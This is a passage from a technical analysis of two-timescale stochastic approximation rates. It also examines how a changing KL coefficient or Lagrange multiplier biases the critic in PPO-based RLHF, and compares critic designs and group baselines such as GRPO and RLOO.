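These two formulas help explain a gap in the theory that lasted until 2025. Thinh Doan had proved that in nonlinear systems the mean squared error falls at least as fast as n^(−2/3), with a_n proportional to n^(−2/3) and b_n proportional to 1/n. These step sizes balance the terms a and b²/a². At this rate, cutting the squared error by a factor of 100 takes 1,000 times as many updates, compared with 100 times as many at a rate of 1/n, the best possible for most noisy problems.

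In *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, Chandak (2025) traced the slower rate to how the earlier proof handled noise in the slow update. A proof that uses only the size of each random movement of y has to treat these movements as if they all went in the same direction. It therefore gives b²/a², although the true effect may be closer to b²/a.

Chandak's proof splits y into two parts. One is a running average of the slow noise,

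U_(n+1) = (1 − b_n) U_n + b_n × noise

and the other is the remainder, z = y − U. The variance of U shrinks in proportion to b_n, while z receives no noise directly and moves smoothly. The proof then measures how well x follows h(z). The algorithm itself stays the same, since U and z exist only in the proof.

Chandak obtains a squared error of order n^(−ν), for any ν between 1/2 and 1, when a_n is proportional to n^(−ν) and b_n to 1/n. At ν = 0.9, reducing this error a hundredfold takes about 167 times as many updates. If both steps are proportional to 1/n, the error is of order 1/n, but the ratio of the steps is constant and has to be below a limit that depends on the problem. Choosing ν slightly below 1 gives a slightly slower rate but is more robust, because it doesn't require knowing this limit.

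The proof assumes that the fast update is a contraction, meaning that for any fixed y it brings any two values of x closer together. It also assumes that the slow update is a contraction when x = h(y). One of Chandak's examples is a Lagrangian method in which x is the quantity to optimize and y is the multiplier. It satisfies the assumptions when the objective is strongly concave and the constraints are linear and independent. A neural network's training objective is not concave in its weights, so the example does not apply directly to RLHF.

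Vidyasagar obtains nearly the same rate as Chandak, but for individual runs rather than the average over many runs. Under exponential stability and unbiased noise with bounded variance, with probability one the squared error falls faster than n^(−η) for every η below 1.

In linear systems, the slow variable's squared error can fall as 1/n for any ν between 1/2 and 1, even though the fast variable's error falls only as n^(−ν). Chandak left open whether nonlinear systems could match this rate. Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, showed that this depends on how smoothly the slow update responds to errors in the fast variable.

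They studied a simplified model in which X is the fast variable's tracking error and Y is the slow variable's distance from y*. In one dimension, with the rates of return set to 1, it reads

X_(n+1) = (1 − a_n) X_n + a_n × noise

Y_(n+1) = (1 − b_n) Y_n + b_n (κX_n + φ(X_n) + noise)

The term κX_n is the linear effect of the fast error on the slow variable, and φ contains the rest. The function φ satisfies |φ(X)| ≤ L|X|^(1+ρ), where ρ is between 0 and 1. A function with a kink, such as |X|, has ρ = 0, and a smooth function such as X² has ρ = 1.

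The linear term turns out to be harmless. Rearranging the update of X gives

X_n = noise + (X_n − X_(n+1))/a_n

The noise averages out over many updates, and in a sum over n most of the differences cancel, because each X enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The remainder φ does not cancel in this way. The fast error fluctuates around zero with a typical size of √a_n, and a function such as |X| or X² is positive on both sides of zero. Its average is therefore positive, of order a_n^((1+ρ)/2), and it always pushes Y in the same direction. Squaring this offset gives the extra term in their theorem:

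E[Y_n²] ≤ C (n^(−1) + n^(−ν(1+ρ)))

The slow variable is guaranteed to converge at the 1/n rate if ν(1 + ρ) is at least 1. With ν = 0.6, a kinked φ slows it to n^(−0.6), while any φ with ρ of at least 2/3 leaves it at 1/n. Since ν is above 1/2, a smooth φ with ρ = 1 never slows it. Sarkar and Aggarwal proved a matching lower bound for φ(X) proportional to |X|^(1+ρ), so the threshold is sharp for the model as a whole. Particular systems can still converge faster, for example if φ is an odd function such as X³, whose positive and negative values can cancel.

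The lower bound applies to the plain update, but a modified update can converge faster. Sarkar and Aggarwal add a third variable that tracks the average of φ(X) at an intermediate speed, and subtract it from the slow update. This restores the 1/n rate for every ρ, but the algorithm must observe φ(X), which is impossible in most real systems without knowing the resting point h(y). The rate for the plain update also holds for general nonlinear systems near their resting point, if one can show separately that the errors stay small there.

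These rates apply to the final values of x and y. Kong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Nonasymptotic CLT and Error Bounds for Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, analyzed averages over the whole run in linear systems. The expected error of these averages falls as 1/√n, or 1/n for the squared error, and the best speed ratio is moderate. A very large separation between the two speeds is therefore useful mainly when the final values matter, as they do when developers deploy a language model's last set of weights.

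### Constant steps

Fine-tuning runs are short compared with the infinite runs these theorems describe. Over the roughly 1,950 batches of a text-continuation run by Ziegler and colleagues, a step size may hardly change. With constant step sizes, the sum of their squares is no longer finite and the ratio b/a no longer tends to zero, so the two-timescale theorem does not apply. The variables approach a neighborhood of the resting point and keep moving inside it, but the influence of their starting values decays exponentially.

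Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, calculated the size of this neighborhood. They assume that x and y stay in a bounded region, that f and g are Lipschitz, and that each variable is pulled toward its resting point with a force at least proportional to its distance. The noise may be correlated over time and may depend on the current x and y. This suits reinforcement learning, where the current policy generates the data. For the fast variable, their bound is

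E|x_n − h(y_n)|² ≤ (1 − aμ)^n |x_0 − h(y_0)|² + C₁a + C₂b + C₃b²/a²

where μ measures the strength of the pull on x, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ do not depend on the step sizes. Once the starting error has faded, and if b is at most a, the bound is of order a + b²/a². These are the two terms of the scalar example, noise in the fast variable and lag behind a moving target. The slow variable's squared distance from y* has a bound of the same order.

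If the system is also smooth enough, the bias, which is the difference between a variable's average over many runs and its resting value, is of the same order as the squared error. A squared error of 0.01 alone guarantees only that the bias is at most 0.1, whereas under the theorem the bias is of order 0.01.

The table shows the bound for a fast step of 0.01, with all constants and the pull on y set to 1 for illustration.

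| Slow step b | Lag term b²/a² | Bound a + b²/a² | Updates to halve y's initial squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 69 |
| 0.003 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 231 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 693 |
| 0.0003 | 0.0009 | 0.011 | 2,310 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 6,931 |

Reducing the slow step b from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the bound about 50 times smaller. Reducing it by another factor of ten only halves the bound, and the effect of y's starting value takes ten times as long to fade. Once b falls below a^(3/2), which is 0.001 here, the noise term dominates and reducing b further doesn't improve the order of the bound. A smaller error then requires a smaller fast step a. With a = 0.001, the turning point falls to b ≈ 0.00003, so reducing the error by a factor of ten makes the slow variable about 32 times slower.

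Speeding up the fast variable has limits too. At b = 0.001, raising a from 0.01 to 0.1 almost eliminates the lag term but increases the bound from 0.02 to 0.10.

Lamouri and colleagues proved that the noise term is unavoidable in general. They constructed a system that satisfies their assumptions and whose squared errors are both at least a constant times a, for every b up to a. The bound therefore has the right order whenever b is at most a^(3/2).

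The evidence for the lag term is weaker. In a simulation, they let x follow y while y moved away from x at a nearly constant speed, like the steadily moving target in the scalar example. The fast variable's squared error was almost exactly b²/a². But a slow variable that keeps moving away violates their stability assumption, and they found no example that satisfies all the assumptions and still shows this term. A better proof may remove the term from the long-run error bound, much as the lag vanished in the scalar example when the target came to rest.

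During training, though, the slow variable can move steadily for a long time. If a controller raises β by 2% in every batch, the fast variable lags behind for as long as the increases continue, even if the lag would vanish by the end of a longer run.

Linear systems again behave better. Kwon, Dotson and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation*, proved that with constant steps the variance of each variable scales only with its own step, while the biases are of order a + b. Lamouri and colleagues give the squared error of the slow variable as b + a². With a = 0.01 and constants of 1, this is 0.0011 at b = 0.001 and 0.0002 at b = 0.0001. In a linear system, it is therefore worth reducing the slow step well below a^(3/2), down to about a². Kwon and colleagues also show that averaging the last part of a run, and combining results from different step sizes to cancel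 their biases, reduces the squared error to order a⁴ plus a term that falls as 1/n.

Sarkar and Aggarwal's calculation may explain the difference. At a constant fast step, a kinked φ shifts the slow variable by about √a, which adds a to its squared error, while a smooth φ shifts it by about a, which adds only a², as in the linear case. This fits another simulation by Lamouri and colleagues, in which the slow variable's error was smaller than their bound. They attribute the smaller error to the smoothness of the system.

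PPO's clipped objective has a kink of this kind. When a token's probability ratio is above the band, the token contributes nothing to the policy update if its advantage is positive, but contributes in full if its advantage is negative. Critic errors that average to zero can therefore still push the update for such a token in one direction. Averaging over a batch of many tokens with different advantages may smooth the kink away, so it is unclear from the theory alone whether PPO behaves more like the kinked case or the smooth one.

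## How a moving coefficient biases the critic

When the KL penalty is part of the token rewards, a critic trained on those rewards, called a mixed critic, has to predict future penalties as well as the final score. Like x in the scalar examples, it follows a moving target, which shifts with every change in β. A short calculation gives the size of the resulting error and shows when it affects the policy. The calculation uses a simplified model and is not a published theorem.

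### The error after a change in β

For a fixed policy, the value of a partly written response s splits into two parts:

V(s) = V_r(s) − β V_KL(s)

Here V_r(s) is the average score still to come and V_KL(s) is the average sum of log ratios still to come. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) uses the same identity for a safety cost, with λ in place of β. The paper notes that a critic can learn this value by bootstrapping if the policy and λ are both fixed. Its algorithm changes both during training, so it gives the critic the largest step size.

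Suppose that the critic has learned the value exactly at an old β, and β then changes. The scores cancel, which leaves

V̂(s) − V(s) = (β_new − β_old) V_KL(s)

V_KL(s) is the KL divergence over the rest of the response, so it is never negative. A rise in β therefore makes the critic overestimate the value of every state, and a fall makes it underestimate. The error is usually largest before the first token, when the whole penalty is still to come, and it is zero once the response has ended.

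The policy changes too, and this moves the critic's target even when β is constant. The total change in the target is

−(β_new − β_old) V_KL + (change in V_r) − β_old (change in V_KL)

with the first V_KL measured under the new policy. The tracking error that comes from the first term is the coefficient lag, and the error that comes from the other two is policy drift.

Policy drift can easily move the critic's target more than the change in β does. Suppose that in the first 50 batches of a run β falls from 0.15 to 0.055, the divergence rises steadily from zero to 4.8 nats, and the average score rises steadily by 1. At the end of this period, the falling β reduces the expected penalty by about 0.005 per batch and the growing divergence increases it by about 0.005, so the two roughly cancel. The rising score moves the target by 0.02 per batch, four times as fast as the change in β alone.

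*Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) makes a similar separation for an environment whose rewards and dynamics change over time. Its bound on the critic's squared error has one group of terms for changes in the rewards and another for changes in the policy. The policy group includes the squared ratio of the policy's step size to the critic's, which is the b²/a² of the two-timescale bounds. In fine-tuning with a frozen reward model, a change in β corresponds to a change in the rewards.

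### The lag behind a steadily rising coefficient

The controller of Ziegler and colleagues can raise β by 2% per batch for many batches in a row. Let β̂ be the coefficient that the critic has learned so far, and let the critic close a fraction q of its remaining error on each batch. If the gap β − β̂ is Δ before a batch, then after the critic's update and the next rise in β it is

(1 − q) Δ + 0.02 β

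The gap becomes a constant share of β once it also grows by 2% per batch. Setting the expression equal to 1.02 Δ gives

Δ / β = 0.02 / (q + 0.02)

The table shows this share for three response rates, along with the error before the first token when β is 0.15 and 6 nats of divergence remain.

| Response rate q | Lag as a share of β | Error before the first token | Batches to halve the lag once β stops |
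|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 16.7% | 0.15 | 7 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.45 | 34 |

The errors are in units of reward, so on Ziegler and colleagues' scale, an error of 0.15 is 15% of a standard deviation. With a target of 6 nats, their controller reaches its maximum rate only at 7.2 nats, where the same lag gives an error of 0.18.

When β falls by 2% per batch, the critic's coefficient β̂ is too high by a fraction 0.02/(q − 0.02) of β, which is 25% at q = 0.1. If q is 0.02 or less, β̂ can't fall as fast as β, and the ratio β̂/β keeps growing. The error in reward units still shrinks eventually, because both coefficients approach zero.

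The formula also works for other growth rates in place of 0.02. TRL's old default settings let β grow by at most 0.26% per batch, which gives a lag of 2.5% at q = 0.1. Some controllers don't limit growth per batch. *PowerGenie* (2026), a system for designing power converters, multiplies β by an exponential of the excess divergence and bounds only β itself. If its value head predicts rewards that include the penalty, one batch with a large excess could cause a large lag.

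The response rate is the most uncertain number here. A developer could measure it by freezing the policy, changing β in the reward calculation and counting how many batches the critic needs to recover. The model also assumes that q is the same for every state, but real critics learn some states faster than others. In addition, a rising β should gradually pull the policy back and reduce V_KL, which would shrink the error.

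The 2019 code, as described in Hugging Face's guide, divides the token rewards by their standard deviation in each minibatch. Since this standard deviation depends on β, changing β also rescales the part of the target that comes from the score. The code also clips changes in the critic's predictions, which can slow the critic's response to a large jump.

### When the error reaches the policy update

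Schulman and colleagues considered bias more harmful than noise, because a biased method can converge to a poor policy even with unlimited data. But an error in the critic doesn't always bias the policy update.

Write e(s) for the critic's error V̂(s) − V(s). With no discounting, each temporal-difference error δ_t is wrong by e(s_(t+1)) − e(s_t). Adding these up with the GAE weights gives the error in the advantage:

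−e(s_t) + (1 − τ) [e(s_(t+1)) + τ e(s_(t+2)) + τ² e(s_(t+3)) + …]

The term −e(s_t) is a harmless baseline error in the prediction made before the token. The bracketed terms come from bootstrapping and can bias the update whenever τ is below 1.

In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) therefore advise against a lower τ for language models and set it to 1 for both the critic's targets and the policy's advantages. But many recipes keep the bootstrapping terms in the policy update. *VAPO* (2025), a method for training reasoning models, recommends τ = 1 for the critic and a smaller value for the policy to make the policy converge faster. It cites an earlier recipe that used 0.95.

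That earlier recipe comes from *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), which claims that any value function can be used at any τ without adding bias. This contradicts Schulman and colleagues, and the derivation doesn't support it. Yuan and colleagues correctly remove the prediction for the current state, but the predictions for later states remain in their final expression. Those predictions add no bias if the critic is accurate, but they can add bias when the critic lags.

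How large are the bootstrapping terms? In the text-continuation tasks, each response had 24 tokens. If the error falls linearly from its first-token value to zero, the bootstrapping terms for the first token add up to a fraction

1 − (1 − τ^N) / (N (1 − τ))

of the first-token error, where N is the number of tokens. For N = 24 and τ = 0.95, this is 0.41. An error of 0.15 before the first token therefore contributes about 0.06 through bootstrapping.

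Most of that 0.06 may be harmless, because only the part that differs between possible tokens biases the update. For coefficient lag, we can calculate this part. In the formula for the advantage, the penalty on a token k positions later appears in the first k bootstrapped predictions, whose weights add up to 1 − τ^k. If the critic's estimates are otherwise exact, the average policy update is therefore the one that would result from charging that penalty at

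β − Δ (1 − τ^k)

The penalty on the chosen token (k = 0) uses the current β. Penalties on later tokens use a weighted average of β and the critic's outdated coefficient. At τ = 0.95, the outdated coefficient has a weight of 5% for the next token, 51% for the token 14 positions later and 99% for the token 100 positions later.

This limits the damage. Suppose one first token leads to 5 more nats of divergence and another leads to 7, spread evenly over the remaining 23 tokens. At β = 0.15, the second token's penalty should be 0.30 larger. With a lag of 16.7%, the policy update uses a difference of about 0.28. The penalty is about 7% too weak, but it still pushes in the right direction, and the critic's lag does not distort the reward model's score.

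Even at τ = 0.95, nearly all of the future penalty in a long response enters the update through the critic, so the update weights distant penalties by about the coefficient that the critic has learned. If β rises steadily and q = 0.1, that coefficient is the value β had about nine batches earlier. For distant tokens, this lag has much the same effect as a delay in the controller.

The same lag can affect response length. No later prediction enters the advantage if the policy ends the response, but if it continues, the advantage includes predictions that are too high while β is rising. A lagging critic therefore makes the advantage of continuing slightly too high when β rises and slightly too low when β falls. The original text-continuation code always sampled 24 tokens, so the lag could not affect length there.

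A much larger critic error did affect length in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues. They initialized the critic from a reward model that gave low scores to unfinished answers. With τ = 0.95, training shortened the model's responses and lowered its mathematics performance, which they attribute to the inflated advantages of early tokens. But an error that depends only on position is a baseline error, which cannot shift the average gradient. The bootstrapping terms may have shortened responses more directly, because continuing led to states that the critic undervalued and ending did not. Pretraining the critic and setting τ = 1 for its targets raised the score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0. Value errors can therefore ruin a run, although this one came from the critic's initialization and not from a moving coefficient.

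Setting τ = 1 for the critic's targets also reduces coefficient lag. A target computed with a lower τ includes the critic's own later predictions, which still reflect the old coefficient. At τ = 0.95, the target for the first of 24 tokens initially contains 41% of the error it is supposed to correct. In the steady case with q = 0.1, solving for the error at every position gives a first-token lag of about 24%, compared with 16.7% at τ = 1. In a response of 1,000 tokens, also at τ = 0.95, the first token's target initially contains 98% of the error, so a critic that would otherwise correct 10% of the error per batch corrects only 0.2%.

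Even at τ = 1, a lagging critic makes the gradient noisier because it is a poor baseline. If returns scatter around their true mean with a standard deviation of 1, a critic error of 0.15 increases the average squared advantage by about 2%, and an error of 0.9 increases it by 81%. Subtracting the batch's average advantage, as the 2019 code does, removes the part of the error that all tokens share.

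The guarantee that a baseline error causes no bias holds exactly only for the first gradient step on a batch. On later steps, such an error can shift the average update because PPO's clipped objective has a kink.

### Jumps, pauses and noise

Suppose β doubles from 0.15 to 0.30 in a single batch, with 6 nats of divergence to come. The critic's error before the first token is immediately 0.15 × 6 = 0.9, almost one standard deviation of reward. It falls to 0.15 after 89 batches at q = 0.02, about 17 at q = 0.1, and three at q = 0.5.

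At τ = 0.95, the first policy update after the jump applies an average coefficient of about 0.24 to the 23 tokens after the first. More than half of the increase therefore takes effect immediately, and the error only delays the rest, which arrives as the critic learns.

Raising β gradually leaves the total lag unchanged. The sum of the gap Δ over all batches until it fades equals the total change in β divided by q, whatever path β takes. Doubling β in one batch therefore gives the same sum as doubling it over 35 batches. The gradual path spreads the error out, so no single update is far off, and gives the policy time to respond while β is still rising.

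When β stops changing, the lag disappears. After a long rise at 2% per batch with q = 0.1, the lag falls by 90% in about 22 batches at constant β. An adaptive coefficient that settles therefore leaves no permanent bias in the critic, at least if the critic can represent the true values. Policy drift, however, continues as long as the policy keeps learning.

Noise is a milder problem than steady movement. If β fluctuates independently around a fixed mean, the critic learns roughly the mean. Its error in any one batch is about as large as the fluctuation in β, but the error averages to zero over many batches. A controller's β doesn't fluctuate independently around a fixed mean, because each update starts from the last value. If each update moves β up or down by 2% at random, the typical lag at q = 0.1 is 4.6%, compared with 16.7% for a steady rise. The lag still averages to zero as long as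 the movements are unrelated to the policy, but a real controller responds to the policy's divergence, so changes in β and changes in the policy can reinforce each other.

### Evidence from entropy tuning

The closest published measurements come from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm used mainly for simulated robots. SAC rewards the policy for entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. A coefficient called the temperature sets the size of this bonus, and the usual version of SAC adjusts it automatically to reach a target entropy. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) includes the temperature in the definition of the critic's value, just as a mixed critic's value includes β. For a fixed policy, a change in the temperature therefore makes the critic wrong by that change times the discounted future entropy.

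In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) compared three versions of SAC. The standard version includes the entropy bonus in the critic's target. SACZero subtracts a moving average from the bonus so that its mean stays near zero, and SACLite removes the bonus from the critic. All three keep the entropy term in the policy's objective.

In a small test, an agent had to walk along a chain of five positions and lost 0.05 points per step until it reached the end. With the temperature fixed at 0.2, the initial entropy bonus was about 0.14 per step, so the agent earned more by walking forever than by finishing, and standard SAC made almost no progress. With automatic tuning, SAC eventually succeeded every time but learned more slowly than the other two. Its average predicted value rose far above the true task reward and then fell.

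That curve mostly shows large values that were correct for the objective SAC was pursuing while the temperature was high, although it looks like coefficient lag. Lag is only the difference between the critic's prediction and the value at the current temperature, and Yu and colleagues did not measure that difference.

Their robot-arm tasks come closer to a test because they have no natural end, so a constant bonus should not change which policy is best. A changing bonus still moves the critic's target, and with a discount factor of 0.98, a lasting change in the bonus can move the target by up to 50 times as much. On a box-pushing task, SACZero did about as well as SACLite, while standard SAC did much worse. Yu and colleagues concluded that the shifting average of the bonus was the main problem. On two other arm tasks, SACZero was also clearly worse than SACLite, which suggests that the bonus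 itself was misdirecting the policy.

The three versions performed similarly on most walking tasks. But in six navigation tasks with a safety constraint, where a Lagrange multiplier changed at the same time as the temperature, standard SAC learned more slowly than the other two versions. On the two hardest tasks, it still violated the constraint at the end of training. Yu and colleagues again blame the moving targets, and note that the multiplier already made the critic's values non-stationary. However, all three versions had the moving multiplier, so the comparison tests only the added effect of the entropy bonus.

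These experiments support the idea that a moving coefficient can slow learning, but they don't isolate the effect of coefficient lag. SACZero changes the objective as well as the stability of the target, and each version goes through a different sequence of temperatures and policies. A clean test would replay the same sequence of coefficients with a fixed policy and compare the critic's estimates with observed returns.

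The box-pushing result is puzzling because, as Kleuker and colleagues point out, SAC's policy depends only on differences between the values of actions, so an error that is equal for all actions in a state has no effect. One possible explanation is that a network estimates the small differences between actions less accurately while it is adjusting to a large shift in the overall level. Kleuker and colleagues tested a related idea by training critics to predict those differences directly. Across 14 tasks and about 27,000 training runs for all the methods they compared, this improved neither performance nor robustness to the choice of settings. The overall level of the values may therefore matter less than the box-pushing task suggests, although this experiment was not designed to test sudden changes in temperature.

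Other researchers have treated the moving target as a practical problem. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Multiphysics Simulation* (2024) rescales the entropy bonus partly for this reason, citing work by Yu and colleagues. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses separate critics for the reward and each cost, so that a change in a multiplier doesn't suddenly change the scale of a critic's target. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) also separates reward and cost because the multiplier may change rapidly.

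In *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2021) lowered the target entropy in steps while training agents on Atari games. They also did this with soft Q-learning, which has no separate policy network and computes its action probabilities directly from the critic's values divided by the temperature. With soft Q-learning, the score in Seaquest fell to zero after the target dropped. The sudden drop in temperature had changed the policy at once, and with it the critic's target values, so much of the damage came through policy drift. SAC was less affected by such drops because its policy network needs time to adapt. A language model in PPO training is also a separate policy network, so a jump in β changes its critic's target immediately but its behavior only over many updates.

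## Critic designs and what each inherits

The coefficient lag calculated above comes from the mixed critic, whose weights store predictions made for an old coefficient. Developers can avoid it by training one critic per reward component, by giving the critic the coefficient as an input, or by moving the KL penalty from the reward into the policy's loss. They can also drop the critic and compare several responses to the same prompt, as GRPO and RLOO do.

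| Design | Does the critic's target depend on the coefficient? | Does policy drift remain? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed critic | Yes | Yes | One critic |
| Separate critics | No | Yes | One critic, or one extra output, per component |
| Critic with the coefficient as an input | Yes, but a change reaches the prediction at once | Yes | Training on many coefficient values |
| KL penalty in the loss | No | Yes | One critic, and early tokens escape the penalty for later drift |
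| Group or leave-one-out baseline | There is no critic | No | Several responses per prompt and noisier advantages |

Memory is a factor in choosing a critic design. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, counts 14 GB for the 16-bit weights of each network with 7 billion parameters. Standard PPO needs four such networks (policy, critic, reference policy and reward model), or 56 GB before gradients and optimizer data.

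### One critic per component

Values and GAE advantages are both linear in the rewards. A developer can therefore train one critic on the score and another on the log ratios, and combine them with the current coefficient:

V̂(s) = V̂_r(s) − β V̂_KL(s)

In the earlier example, β doubled from 0.15 to 0.30 with 6 nats of KL still to come, and the mixed critic's prediction was immediately off by 0.9. Separate critics avoid this error because the KL critic predicts 6 nats regardless of β.

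Policy drift can still make the KL critic inaccurate, and a higher β magnifies the effect of that error on the combined value. If the divergence still to come has risen to 6 nats and the KL critic still predicts 5, the combined value is too high by 0.15 at β = 0.15 and by 0.30 at β = 0.30.

Separate critics also keep the coefficient out of the noise in the critic's training. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, show that the expected squared gradient of a critic's last layer is proportional to

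(prediction error)² + variance of the return

As the predictions improve, the second term dominates, and prompts with highly variable returns have the most influence on the critic. In a mixed critic, this variance depends on the coefficient λ. Suppose half the responses to a prompt have a cost of 1 and the rest a cost of 0, independently of their scores. The cost then adds 0.25λ² to the variance of the return, an increase of 0.25 at λ = 1 and 6.25 at λ = 5. For a separate cost critic, the variance is 0.25 at any λ.

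A second full-size critic adds another 14 GB of weights in Lambert's example, and it also has to be trained. Giving one network two outputs uses less memory and compute and still keeps the targets independent of the coefficient, but because the outputs share weights, fitting one can make the other less accurate.

An even simpler option is to leave the penalty out of the critic entirely. Zhou and colleagues mention that the JustRL-II recipe does this with a penalty on response length. With a KL penalty and τ = 1, such a critic is a poor baseline but adds no bias. At β = 0.15 with 6 nats of KL still to come, its prediction is always 0.9 too high, which makes the average squared advantage 81% larger by the earlier calculation.

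### Safe RLHF's two critics

Dai and colleagues used separate critics for the reward and the cost. With half the KL penalty assigned to each, their targets are

V_r(s) − (β/2) V_KL(s) and V_C(s) + (β/2) V_KL(s)

where V_C is the average cost still to come. Neither target contains λ, so coefficient lag disappears however fast λ moves. This is useful under Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule, which can double λ in 13 updates. The lag would return if a developer also adapted β, because both targets contain it.

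The multiplier λ enters only when the policy update combines the two advantages and divides by 1 + λ. As shown earlier, this gives the KL penalty a weight of (1 + λ)β/2 relative to the score, so changing λ to adjust the weight on harm also changes the pull toward the reference policy. The three training rounds began with λ at 1, 0.5 and 1, so the KL penalty's relative weight began at 0.1, 0.075 and 0.1.

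The effect on the best policy is easy to calculate. For a fixed λ, it is proportional to

π_ref exp(2(r − λC) / ((1 + λ)β))

As λ grows, the score's influence shrinks toward zero and the cost's influence approaches 2/β. At λ = 5, the score has a third of the influence it has at λ = 1. In an ordinary Lagrangian with a fixed β, the score's influence would stay constant and the cost's would grow without limit.

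Because of the ceiling, some cost limits may be out of reach. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the fuller response, which has a cost of 1, a probability of 10%. If β = 1, even an infinite λ lowers that probability only to 1.5%. At Safe RLHF's β of 0.1, it becomes negligible.

A separate problem is that the published loss clips the reward and cost terms individually, each with PPO's usual minimum, and then subtracts the cost term. The subtraction reverses the effect of the minimum. If a token raises the cost and its probability ratio is already above PPO's clipping range, the cost term doesn't lower the token's probability, although ordinary PPO would. The Safe Policy Optimization library avoids this by combining the two advantages before clipping.

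The method needs six networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward and cost models, and the two critics. If each has 7 billion parameters, their weights take up 84 GB in total.

### The coefficient as an input

A critic could also take β as an input and predict V̂(s, β). When β changed, the prediction would change at once, without retraining.

For a fixed policy, the correct value is V_r(s) − β V_KL(s), which is a straight line in β. Separate critics for V_r and V_KL have this form built in, while a single critic with β as an input has to learn it. Since β is usually the same for a whole batch, each batch provides targets at only one point on the line, and the critic must extrapolate when β reaches a new value. Storing the scores and log ratios separately would solve this, because the training code could then compute targets for many values of β from the same responses.

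β is less useful as a critic input because it doesn't identify the policy. During training, β may pass through 0.1 early on its way down and again much later on its way up, with very different policies each time. If the policy were always close to the optimum for the current β, the critic could learn how V_r and V_KL change with β and so anticipate some of the policy drift.

A critic usually needs constant retraining to follow the policy, which *V₀* (2026) calls a "coupling dilemma". *V₀* instead gives the value model information about the policy as context. This addresses policy drift, but the model predicts values only at state zero, before the response begins. That prediction can serve as a baseline, but GAE also needs predictions at later states when τ is below 1.

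### The KL penalty in the loss

The KL penalty is an explicit function of the policy's probabilities, so training code can differentiate it directly, computing advantages from the raw score and adding β times the per-token KL divergence to the policy's loss. Lambert notes that this placement, standard in GRPO, keeps the penalty from interacting with the advantage estimates. The same placement also works with a critic. Zhou and colleagues train their critic on the final score and put the KL term in the policy's loss, so changing β would not affect the critic's target.

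A safety cost can't be moved into the loss this way, because the cost model scores finished text and the policy can learn from that score only through an advantage.

Whether the KL penalty is in the reward or in the loss changes what the policy learns. If it is in the reward, a token's advantage includes the divergence it causes later in the response, whereas with the penalty in the loss, each token is penalized only for the divergence at its own position.

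Suppose a response starts with token A or B, each with a reference probability of 0.5. After A, the score is always 0.5. After B, the reference policy has a 10% chance of reaching an ending that scores 1, and otherwise scores 0. With β = 0.25, the best policy after B reaches the good ending 86% of the time, at a divergence of 1.58 nats. With the penalty in the reward, this later divergence counts against B, and the best policy chooses B 46% of the time. With the penalty in the loss, and exact KL gradients, the first token's update includes the expected score after each token but not the later divergence, and training settles on choosing B 81% of the time. The average divergence of the whole response is then 1.48 nats instead of 0.74, and the penalized reward is lower.

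This can cause more distortion than coefficient lag. In the earlier example of two possible first tokens, the lagging mixed critic reduced the difference between their later penalties only from 0.30 to 0.28. With the penalty in the loss, the first token's update leaves out this difference entirely. An adaptive β can still bring the total divergence to its target, but too much of that divergence will come from openings that require a lot of drift later.

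### Baselines without a critic

RLOO samples K responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other K − 1. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In both methods, every token in a response has the same advantage.

Group baselines remove stored value error because they use only rewards from the current batch, so a new λ enters a response's reward and its baseline at the same time. They also remove policy drift, because the same policy writes all the responses in a group.

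A leave-one-out baseline leaves more noise than an accurate critic does. If the returns for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the average squared advantage with K responses is 1 + 1/(K − 1), which is 2 for two responses and 1.07 for 16. A critic has to be wrong by 0.26 before its first-token baseline is as noisy as that of 16 responses, well above the error of 0.15 in the earlier coefficient-lag example.

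The comparison favors the critic even more for later tokens. If a mistake midway through a solution lowers the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.1, an accurate critic's baseline drops to 0.1 for the tokens that follow, while a group baseline stays near 0.5.

The policy still lags the coefficient, because a new λ changes the advantages immediately but the policy needs many updates to reach its new optimum. If it closes 5% of the remaining distance per batch, it takes about 14 batches to get halfway.

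### How group normalization rescales the penalty

GRPO divides each response's advantage by σ, the standard deviation of rewards in its group, which changes the effective weight of a penalty even when its coefficient is constant. With the KL term in the loss, the effective KL weight per point of reward is βσ, where β is the KL coefficient. For a reward of 0 or 1, σ is 0.5 when half the responses to a prompt are correct and 0.1 when 99% are, so the effective KL weight falls by a factor of five as the policy improves from 50% to 99%. RLOO avoids this because it doesn't divide by σ.

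If the KL penalty is in the reward instead, the coefficient can almost cancel out. Suppose β = 0.001 and the log ratios of whole responses in a group have a standard deviation of 2 nats. In a group where half the responses are correct, the penalty contributes only about 0.004 to the standard deviation of the advantages. If every response is correct, the rewards differ only by the penalty. Normalization then scales the advantages to a standard deviation of about 1, so doubling β has almost no effect.

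Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, studied this problem for adaptive multipliers. If training code combines the reward and cost first and then normalizes the sum, the effective weight on the standardized cost is

λ σ_C / σ_S

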